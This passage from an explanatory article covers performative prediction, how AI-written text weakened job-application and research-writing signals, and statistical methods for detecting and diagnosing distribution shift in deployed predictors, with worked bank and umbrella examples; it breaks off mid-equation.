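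Lucas objected that the relationship between inflation and employment came from decisions that firms and workers based partly on what they expected the government to do. For example, a firm that sees its prices rise may hire more people because it thinks demand for its goods has grown. If the government keeps inflation high, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages, and the extra hiring stops. A model fitted under the old policy would have predicted a permanent gain in employment.

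The same model might still forecast well as long as the policy didn't change. But Lucas denied that anyone could use it to compare policies without knowing how people would respond to each one.

The Lucas critique shows that a relationship can change with policy, but not by how much. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes affected people's behaviour, and argued that the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s mostly had other causes. The critique is therefore a good reason to distrust a correlation when someone proposes to act on it, but estimating the size of the problem requires evidence about the particular case.

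### Predictors that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned this problem into a mathematical theory. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one example, a bank considers a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the predictor in use. Each predictor has its own distribution, namely the signals and outcomes that would result if someone made decisions with it. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the predictor's loss (a measure of its error) on a case Z = (X, Y), its average loss in use is its performative risk:

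$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Changing θ now has two effects, since it alters both the predictions and the data. This leads to two different ideas of a good predictor. An optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable predictor has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so retraining it on those data would return the same predictor:

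$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a simplified bank. Suppose that, when every customer pays the same interest rate, 60% of those who have missed a payment in the past go on to default, compared with 40% of the others. (These rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank gives each customer a risk score of 0.5 + θ if they have missed a payment and 0.5 − θ if they have not. It then charges more for higher scores, which changes the default rates to

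$$0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3\,\theta \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 - 0.1 - 0.3\,\theta$$

The bank first trains its predictor on data from before it used scores. This predictor has θ = 0.1 and gives customers with a missed payment a score of 60%. The higher interest rate then raises their default rate to 63%. After the bank retrains on the new data, their score rises to 63%, their interest rate goes up again, and 63.9% of them default. The table tracks these customers, except for the last column, which shows the mean squared error over all the bank's customers.

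| Predictor | Score after a missed payment | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before scoring | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Retrained once | 63% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| Retrained twice | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable predictor's scores match the default rates exactly, but the optimal predictor has lower prediction error even though its scores are wrong. It exaggerates the difference between the two groups, which makes customers with a missed payment more likely to default and the others less likely. Their outcomes become easier to predict, by enough to outweigh the error in the scores. The predictor is optimal only in prediction error, and it is the worst in the table for customers who have missed a payment.

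The bank could easily mistake a rise in defaults from 60% to 63% for the effect of a weakening economy, and it could not tell from the records alone whether the economy was the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting drift caused by a predictor's own output.

Retraining reached the stable predictor quickly in this example because each round left only 0.3 times the previous distance to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result using three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the predictor's parameters change by one unit. (They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another.) The second quantity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their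 best values. The third, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In the bank's case, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.3, so the condition holds. The condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining can also converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for any ε at or above γ/β there are cases in which retraining never converges.

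They also give an example with no stable predictor, which resembles an extreme version of the pneumonia case. Suppose every patient in some group dies at home and survives in hospital, and the hospital admits them only if their predicted risk of death is at least one half. If the model predicts survival, the hospital sends them home and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts death, so the hospital admits them and they survive. After the next retraining, the model predicts survival again, and the cycle continues as long as the hospital keeps retraining it.

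Even when a stable predictor exists, it may not be good enough. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together if the loss meets certain conditions, but the bound on the distance between them grows in proportion to ε. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that the two can be far apart. They identify when it is practical to minimise the performative risk directly, and develop algorithms for doing so. In the bank's case, the gap grows quickly. If ε rises from 0.3 to 0.39, the stable score for customers with a missed payment rises only from 64% to 66%, but the optimal score rises from 75% to 95%.

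The theory makes strong assumptions about how people respond. D(θ) must stay fixed, so a bank that uses the same predictor in two years must get the same data both times. This assumption fails if there is a recession between those years or if customers slowly work out how the scores operate. The convergence result also requires that small changes in the predictor have only small effects on the data. The hospital's cut-off at one half violates this, because a tiny change in predicted risk can decide whether a whole group of patients gets a bed.

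However, the theory does not require knowing what people want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that it assumes smooth responses, while other approaches model people's goals. This makes the theory more general, but a bank would still have to find out how strongly its customers react before it could tell whether the condition holds.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants could change three of ten inputs, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when inputs were hard to change, because applicants then made only small changes, but it failed to settle when inputs were easy to change. One variant, which adjusts the predictor a little at a time, settled in some cases where the theory gave no guarantee, so the formal limits can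 be too cautious. But the researchers programmed the applicants to respond smoothly, so the simulation is not evidence that real borrowers respond that way.

### Job applications that took effort to write

The simulated applicants improved their scores without becoming any more likely to repay their loans. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal people would like to fake can stay informative if it is easier to send for those who have the quality it indicates. Everyone could send the signal, but only those people find it worthwhile. A technology that makes the signal easy for everyone to send can therefore make it uninformative.

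*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies such a change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price (a "bid") and a written proposal. The paper uses data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications, and divides the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the website added its own tool, which writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

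To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood its goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same worker, it got no points for tailoring. The total score could range from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

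The study measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, that time averaged only about a minute and a half. The measure is rough because it was usable for only about 60% of applications in that period, and a worker may do other things between clicking and submitting.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was about $150. Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring proposals. The same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when spending more time on them, and among hired workers, each extra point in the score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Effort explained much of this link. With other characteristics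 of the application held constant, the link between score and completion shrank by 41% when Galdin and Silbert also controlled for time spent.

In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the average score was 7.5, up from 5.2, and proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.9. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was now worth only as much as a $15 lower bid. The score no longer predicted whether hired workers completed the job well. The sample of completed jobs was much smaller than before, but the new estimate was still precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

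Employers lost interest even though scores varied more than before, because the variation no longer reflected the effort they cared about. Among proposals written with the tool, those that workers had spent longer on scored lower. Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern with several simpler measures of the similarity between a proposal and its job post, which suggests that it wasn't just the result of a language model giving higher scores to text by other language models.

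Language models can also write code, so they may have changed the jobs as well as the applications. If weaker programmers could now do the work just as well, a good proposal would stop predicting success even if it still identified the better programmers. This may be part of the explanation, but the time a worker spent on an application still predicted a five-star result almost as strongly as before. Differences between workers evidently still mattered, but the proposals no longer revealed them.

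Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate the harm from losing the signal. They estimated workers' abilities and costs from data before ChatGPT, then calculated whom employers would hire if proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated effects of losing the signal completely with everything else unchanged, not counts of actual hires on the website. Real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

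The result also depends on an estimate that more able workers tend to have higher costs (a correlation of 0.19). Without proposals, employers in the simulation relied more on price, and the more able workers found it harder to offer the lowest price. The average wage fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in June and July 2021. A random half got automatic suggestions on spelling, grammar and style while writing their profiles, which raised their chance of being hired by 8%. If good writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed with some of the extra workers they hired, but average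 ratings were almost the same in both groups (8.84 and 8.835 out of 10). Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see who is suitable, and that assistance therefore makes hiring better informed.

The two results are compatible because the tools did different things. The suggestions in 2021 corrected what people had written about themselves, while a language model can make applicants appear to have studied a job post they have hardly read. Galdin and Silbert's data support this distinction. Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring, but there was no clear sign that they valued general qualities, including good English. The 2021 experiment also lasted only about five weeks and covered only new members, so employers had little reason to change how they read profiles.

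### Complex writing in research papers

Editors and reviewers also use writing as a rough guide to quality, since a precise account of difficult work suggests that its authors took care. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined whether this still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) dated January 2018 to June 2024 from three archives that together cover most of the natural and social sciences.

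To find papers written with assistance, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions of those earlier abstracts that a language model had rewritten. They measured complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

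Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of assistance, but less likely if they did. The pattern held in all three archives and when Kusumegi and colleagues took account of field and month of posting. They repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference in 2024, using reviewers' scores in place of publication, and found the same reversal. The scores are a valuable check because every conference submission had them, whereas many preprints from 2024 had had little time to get through peer review by June.

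The check still relies on telling assisted papers from unassisted ones, which is the weakest part of the study. The method uses only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses papers whose authors heavily edited a language model's text. Random mistakes would mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so the true contrast would be larger than the measured one. But the mistakes may not be random, because someone who edits heavily may also do more careful research. In that case, the papers the method labels as assisted would be the less careful ones.

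Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that using a language model causes the reversal, because writers chose whether to use one, and those with weaker results may have relied on it more. The researchers also note that their data come from an early period and that better models could strengthen, weaken or reverse these effects.

If language models had only made complex writing easier to produce, complexity should have become uninformative, as tailoring did on Freelancer.com. A negative relationship needs a further explanation. Careful authors may simplify the model's text, so that the most complex writing comes from those who changed it least. This would also fit the finding that tool-written job proposals scored lower when workers had spent longer on them, but it remains a guess.

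Whether authors used a language model is a context hidden from the editor, who therefore sees an average of two opposite relationships. That average shifts as more authors adopt the tools. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they began using language models, depending on the archive. Editors therefore have more papers to screen just as a familiar shortcut becomes unreliable. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on the reputation of authors and their institutions.

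## Detecting the change from observed outcomes

A signal's meaning can change while the inputs look exactly as they did before, and then the change can be detected only by comparing forecasts with observed outcomes. Errors usually become more frequent when the signal no longer predicts the outcome, but it is hard to decide how many errors are too many. A predictor that errs on 6% of days will be wrong at least twice in about one week out of sixteen by chance. Raising an alarm after every such week will therefore produce many false alarms, while waiting for stronger evidence lets bad forecasts continue if the signal has changed.

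### Counting mistakes

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple rule called the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After each labelled case *i*, DDM updates the predictor's error rate so far, $p_i$, and the standard deviation that chance would give it:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point at which $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, and an alarm when

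$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

Suppose the umbrella rule has run for 200 labelled days with its usual error of 6%. Protests then begin to fall on 40% of days. The rule errs on 73% of protest days, so its overall error jumps to 33%. When the protests begin, $p_{\min}$ is 0.06 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.017, which puts the alarm level at 0.110. The average error still includes the 200 days before the protests, so it rises slowly. The warning comes after about 12 days and the alarm after about 26. By then the rule has made about 21 mistakes in 226 days, which gives an error rate of 9.1% and a standard deviation of 1.9%.

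Late labels delay detection further. If the weather service confirms each day's rain 30 days afterwards, the alarm comes 56 days after the protests began instead of 26, and by then the rule has made about 18 wrong forecasts instead of nine. A better statistical method cannot remove those 30 days, because no outcomes from the new context are available to analyse until they have passed.

DDM also becomes slower after a long quiet period. If the rule had run for 2,000 days at 6% error before the protests, the alarm would take about 80 days, because the new mistakes would have to raise an average taken over many more days. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) describes both DDM and ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which avoids this problem. ADWIN keeps a window of recent cases, splits it into an older and a newer part, and compares their average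 errors. While the averages are similar, the window grows. When they differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals a change and shortens the window. It would compare 6% directly with 33%, however long the quiet period lasted. ADWIN also has a delay, because the newer part must contain enough cases to rule out chance.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets in which they controlled when the right answers changed. After each alarm, the learning algorithm restarted with only the cases since the earlier warning. This lowered a neural network's final error on all eight, in one case from 35% to 0.2%. With a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, it helped on only four.

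The real data set, on electricity prices in New South Wales from 1996 to 1998, is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether or when the relationship changed. A decision tree that used DDM had an error of 10.4% on the last day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. But a day has only 48 half-hour periods, so the tree with DDM made five mistakes and the other made nine. Over the last week, they made 67 and 79 mistakes in 336 periods. DDM probably helped, but the evidence that it detected actual changes comes mostly from the artificial data.

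### A limit on false alarms

Gama and colleagues chose DDM's alarm level to give about 99% confidence, but that figure applies to a single check. DDM checks after every label, so the risk of at least one false alarm grows over time. With twenty independent checks that each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 64%, and a monitor that runs for years makes thousands of checks.

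Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs. It also ignores benign shifts. The user first sets a tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, for how far the risk (the expected loss) may rise above its original value. A labelled sample from the original context gives an upper confidence bound on the original risk, $U_S$. Labels from deployment give a lower confidence bound on the current risk, $L_t$, which the test updates as they arrive. It raises an alarm when

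$$L_t > U_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

An ordinary confidence bound would not be good enough here, because it holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. If $U_S$ fails with probability at most $\delta_S$ and the sequence fails with probability at most $\delta_T$, then for a benign shift

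$$P(\text{an alarm at any time}) \le \delta_S + \delta_T$$

The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The shift can be of any kind, and the context may keep changing during deployment. If it does, the test applies to the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses so far. The guarantee still holds when labels arrive late and in batches, but the delay postpones the alarm.

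The guarantee makes the test slower. Suppose the umbrella rule had an error of 6% on 1,000 labelled days before deployment. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, gives an upper bound of 9.9% on that rule's expected error, with $\delta_S = 0.05$. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the lower bound on the error after deployment has to exceed 14.9% to raise an alarm. Suppose protests already fall on 40% of days when monitoring starts, with $\delta_T = 0.05$. According to an approximation in Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the alarm would take about 60 labelled days at best.

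A worse shift would be detected sooner. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the loss.

The running risk has the same weakness as DDM's average. If the protests began after 200 quiet days of monitoring, the running risk would not pass 14.9% for another 98 days, and the alarm would come even later. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy: start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. But if new tests keep starting forever, one will eventually give a false alarm, so the user has to settle for a long average time between false alarms.

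### Betting that the context has changed

Conformal test martingales also limit false alarms however long they run, but they test for any change in the data, whether or not it raises the error. They use a conformity score, a measure of how typical a case is. For the umbrella predictor, the score could be the probability it gave to the weather that occurred. Each new case gets a p-value, which is roughly the fraction of cases so far with a score no higher than its own, with ties broken at random. If the order of the cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

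The test works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. Before each case, the gambler chooses a function $f_i$ that determines how the capital will change for each possible p-value. The function must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so the bet is fair if nothing has changed. After *n* cases the capital is

$$S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p_i)$$

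This product is the martingale. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a δ chance of ever reaching a capital of 1/δ. An alarm that goes off when capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

In the umbrella example, the least typical days are those on which the rule is wrong. They make up 6% of ordinary days and have p-values below 0.06. A gambler could choose a bet that multiplies the capital by 5 for such a p-value and by about 0.745 for any other. The bet is fair because 0.06 × 5 + 0.94 × 0.745 is about 1. On ordinary days, the capital shrinks over time. Once protests fall on 40% of days, about a third of the p-values are below 0.06, and the capital grows by about 40% a day, passing 100 after about two weeks.

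That is faster than the other methods, but partly because this gambler started on the right day with a well-chosen bet. Someone who had made the same bet through 200 quiet days would have almost nothing left, so a practical strategy has to keep some capital in reserve.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that a conformal martingale can raise an alarm for a harmless change. In the wetter season, for example, rainy days with umbrellas go from 18% to 45% of all days, which makes the p-values uneven, although the rule's error rises only from 6% to 7.5%. The alarm would be useful to a forecaster who wants to correct the base rate of rain, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the rule still works. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that the method depends heavily on the choice of score.

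### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

A martingale cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows how large such a change can be. In its example, X and Y are both normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the best prediction of Y is 0.5X. The score is the true probability density of Y given X, which depends only on the size of the prediction error, Y − 0.5X.

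After 10,000 cases, Hallberg Szabadváry shifted the averages of X and Y. When both rose by 2, the average error rose to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the gambler's capital passed 10²⁵⁵. When X rose by 20 and Y by 10, the average error stayed at 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. The capital fell, even though the new cases lay far from all the old ones. No other betting strategy could have detected this change, because the p-values were still evenly spread.

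A different score, the Mahalanobis distance, would have revealed the shift that the martingale missed. It measures how far a case lies from the centre of the old data, in units that account for the data's spread and correlation. The centre moved by 20 of these units in that shift, but by only 2.3 in the one that the martingale detected. Hallberg Szabadváry found that a weighted average of the two scores detected the larger shift.

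It is debatable whether the test failed here. The larger shift was a covariate shift, so P(Y|X) did not change and the predictions were as accurate as before, as Hallberg Szabadváry acknowledges. The paper also warns that a good predictive score could miss "semantic inversions", but its example contains none.

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a more harmful case. A classifier recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy, and the score was its confidence in its most likely answer. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in the test data with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five with the closest scores. The martingale behaved as it had with digits, although every image was now a letter and every answer was wrong. When the letters were chosen at random from the whole set, the martingale's capital grew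 exponentially. However, the score used only the inputs, and anyone who labelled the images would have noticed the letters at once. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against monitoring a classifier's confidence than against monitoring its outcomes.

The October paper also measures how much of a change a given score can miss. Let P be the old distribution and T the new one. Among all the distributions with the same scores as P, let Q* be the closest to T. Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence between old and new then splits into two parts:

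$$D(P\,\|\,T) = D(P\,\|\,Q^*) + D(Q^*\,\|\,T)$$

No martingale that uses the score can detect the first part, while the second is the difference in the scores themselves. The first part is zero if the score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a case is under the new distribution and under the old one. For example, dry days with umbrellas are 18 times as common during a protest as on ordinary days (72% against 4%), while dry days without umbrellas are about a tenth as common. To use these ratios as the score, a developer would have to know the new context beforehand, and the score could still miss other changes.

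An appendix to the same paper shows that monitors can miss a change even when they use labels. It uses the score from the Gaussian example, which ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low. Suppose forecasts used to be too high as often as too low, and after a change they are always too low, by amounts with the same distribution as before. P(Y|X) has changed, but the distribution of scores has not, so the capital will not grow. The average squared error is also the same, so a test of that risk would not raise an alarm either. Yet adding the right constant to every forecast would remove 64% of the squared error. A score that kept the sign of each error would reveal the change.

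### When labels are scarce

If each label costs money, a monitor may have true labels for only a few cases. Zhang and colleagues supplement them with labels from a second model. Suppose that *n* cases have a true label *y* and another *N* cases do not. The second model provides a label ỹ for all of them. If *f* is the monitored predictor and ℓ its loss, the estimate of the risk is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i) - \eta\,\ell(f(x_i),\tilde{y}_i)\Big]$$

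The first term is the average loss according to the second model's labels. The second term uses the few true labels to correct that average. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the second model, and when η is 0, the estimate uses only the true labels.

For example, suppose a second model labels the weather in each photograph from the sky. The umbrella rule disagrees with these labels on 25% of 1,000 photographs. On another 50 photographs with true labels, the rule's error is 34% when measured against the true labels and 28% when measured against the second model's labels. With η = 1, the estimated error is 25% + 34% − 28% = 31%.

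The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the expected contributions of that model's labels to the two terms cancel. This requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which can trigger an alarm sooner. But with η = 1 the estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the confidence bounds have to allow for this. If the second model's labels aren't informative enough to make up for the wider range, the method detects the change later than it would using the true labels alone.

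Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which still limits false alarms. In most of their experiments, they set that limit at 25%, which is high for practical use, and provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to a classifier's images, and the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the new method did so at about step 760. An existing method that used no true labels from deployment did not raise an alarm during the experiment.

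A second experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions, which became harder from step 200 onwards. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone and at about step 500 with the new method. With other labelling models, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 for the weakest to step 450 for GPT-4.1, so the delay shrank by between 8% and about a third. These figures are for a version that adjusts η to past data. With η fixed at 1, the weakest labelling model averaged step 528, which is almost no improvement. In repeated runs without a harmful shift, false alarms stayed below the limit. The method works as intended, but using 15 unlabelled cases for every label reduced the delay only moderately.

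*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a method that chooses which cases people should label. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 cases by similarity, and an expert labels one from each group. It then spreads the most recent labels to neighbouring cases and trains a second predictor, the inspector, on the result. If the context has changed, the inspector's predictions should begin to differ from the deployed predictor's, and CDSeer raises an alarm when this disagreement increases enough. The expert can label several cases in one session and swap a difficult case for an easier one from the same group.

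Pham and colleagues compared CDSeer with the Page–Hinkley test, which monitors the error rate and requires every label, and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its predictor has low confidence. The table gives results for three of their data sets. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes that the method detected.

| Data | Method | Labels used | Precision | Recall |
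|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion in Ericsson routers | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| | ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Artificial data ("Sine") | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| | ECHO | 0.03% | 100% | 50% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 48.1% | 80% |
| Daily rain in Nebraska | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 6.5% | 100% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 15.0% | 80% |

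The rain data cover about fifty years at an air force base, so CDSeer used only about two labelled days a year. Nobody knows when the relationship between the weather measurements and rain changed. For this data set and two others, Pham and colleagues ran the Page–Hinkley test without retraining the predictor and used the three or more alarms it raised as the reference for true changes. By that standard, about six out of seven of CDSeer's alarms on the rain data were false. But even the Page–Hinkley test matched only two thirds of the reference alarms when the predictor was retrained after each alarm. The router and artificial data are better evidence because their changes are known. They suggest that CDSeer finds most changes with very few labels but raises a fair number of false alarms.

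Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, CDSeer offers no limit on false alarms. It also assumes that similar cases have the same label. This would be a problem during a protest, when similar photographs could come from both rainy and dry days.

Another way to save labels is to request them only when something looks wrong. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses a first test that monitors the inputs or the classifier's uncertainty without any labels. If this test finds a change, the method requests labels for cases around that time, and a second test confirms or rejects the alarm. Yu and colleagues report better results than DDM with far fewer labels. Their method would probably request labels soon after the umbrella protests began, because umbrellas become much more common. But it would not request them if the signal's meaning changed without affecting anything the first test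 monitors.

### When the error rate misleads

Even with every label available, an increase in error doesn't prove that a signal's meaning has changed. The picture editor's selection doubled the rule's error without changing what umbrellas implied about rain. DDM could raise an alarm, but a new model trained on the editor's collection would learn the same rule.

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) therefore examines instead whether the best model of a given type has changed. For some flexible types, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, a change in P(X) alone cannot alter the best model, so there is no need to discard the older data.

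The reverse can also happen, as it did with the forecasts that were always too low. Suppose people in the umbrella example use umbrellas for shade less often, so that umbrellas appear on 2.5% of dry days instead of 5%. People also become more careless about rain, and umbrellas appear on 80% of rainy days instead of 90%. The rule now misses rain on 4% of all days, up from 2%, and wrongly predicts it on 2%, down from 4%. The total error is still 6%, so a monitor that counts mistakes would not detect the change. Yet the chance of rain given umbrellas has risen from 82% to 89%, and the chance of rain without them has nearly doubled, from 2.6% to 4.9%. The rule has become worse for someone who minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella.

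A change that affects few cases can also be hard to see in the average error. Aguiar and Cano call such changes local and warn that they can be hard to detect while still making predictions worse for those cases. For example, protests on 1% of days would leave the umbrella rule's error far below DDM's alarm level of 11%.

For these reasons, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) concludes that monitoring the loss is not generally suitable for detecting whether the data have changed. That conclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but a user who only needs to know whether the predictor's error is still acceptable has good reason to monitor the loss, provided that the loss measures the mistakes that matter.

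### Labels that depend on decisions

Methods that count mistakes also assume that the labelled cases represent all the cases. This assumption often fails for loans, partly because of timing. A bank learns of a default when it happens, but learns that a loan has been repaid only at the end of its term. The first labels from a new group of loans are therefore all defaults, and a monitor that counted labels as they arrived would start with a default rate of 100%. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for example by the share in default after six months.

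A more serious problem is that only approved borrowers can default. Suppose a bank rejects everyone who has missed a payment because 60% of them used to default. A fault in a payment system then causes many reliable customers to miss a payment, so only 20% of applicants with a missed payment would now default if approved. This change doesn't appear in the bank's outcome data because the bank has no labels for the applicants it rejects. Its error rate among approved borrowers stays the same, and it continues to reject applicants who would have repaid. If approved borrowers had become riskier instead, the bank would have found out from their defaults.

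The bank's own decisions can also change the error rate. If it becomes stricter, fewer of its borrowers may default even though neither the predictor nor the applicants have changed. Labels from a second model do not solve the problem, because the bank can check them only against approved borrowers, and the labels may be wrong in a different way for the people it rejected.

One solution is for the bank to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves one in fifty, each of those loans represents fifty applicants, so the bank can estimate the default rate for the whole group. It has to accept some losses to get these labels. While the old default rate holds, 60 of every 100 such loans will default. The same experiment with high-risk pneumonia patients would be unethical.

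## Working out what changed after accuracy has fallen

An alarm shows that a predictor has become less accurate, but the right remedy depends on the reason. Retraining on new photographs would produce the same umbrella rule after the picture editor's selection, but a different one during a protest. An analyst can often tell these situations apart with fewer labelled examples than a new predictor would need.

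### Two ways to divide the same loss

The umbrella rule's error rate rises from 6% on ordinary days to 73% on protest days, for two reasons. The share of photographs with umbrellas rises from 22% to 91%, and umbrellas no longer indicate rain.

On ordinary days the rule errs on 18.2% of photographs with umbrellas and 2.6% of those without. To find out what the extra umbrellas would do by themselves, an analyst can give the ordinary photographs with umbrellas more weight, until they make up 91% of the total:

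$$0.91 \times 0.182 + 0.09 \times 0.026 \approx 0.17$$

The error would have risen from 6% to 17% if umbrellas had become more common but kept their meaning. About 11 points of the 67-point increase therefore come from seeing more umbrellas, and the other 56 from their changed meaning. By the same calculation, the whole increase for the editor's selection comes from the extra umbrellas.

The analyst could instead start from the protest photographs and reweight them to match the usual frequency of umbrellas. On protest days the rule errs on 79% of photographs with umbrellas and 11% of those without, so its error would be 26% if umbrellas were as rare as usual. By this calculation, the changed meaning accounts for only 20 points and the extra umbrellas for 47. Both calculations are correct. The changed meaning causes more errors when umbrellas are common, and the two calculations assign those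 additional errors to different causes. The share of a loss attributed to concept shift therefore depends on which convention the analyst uses.

### Comparing the contexts on the inputs they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a convention that lies between these two. They call the old distribution P and the new one Q, and write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the predictor's expected loss on an input x in each. They then introduce a third distribution of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both contexts. The increase in loss becomes a sum of three differences:

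$$
\begin{aligned}
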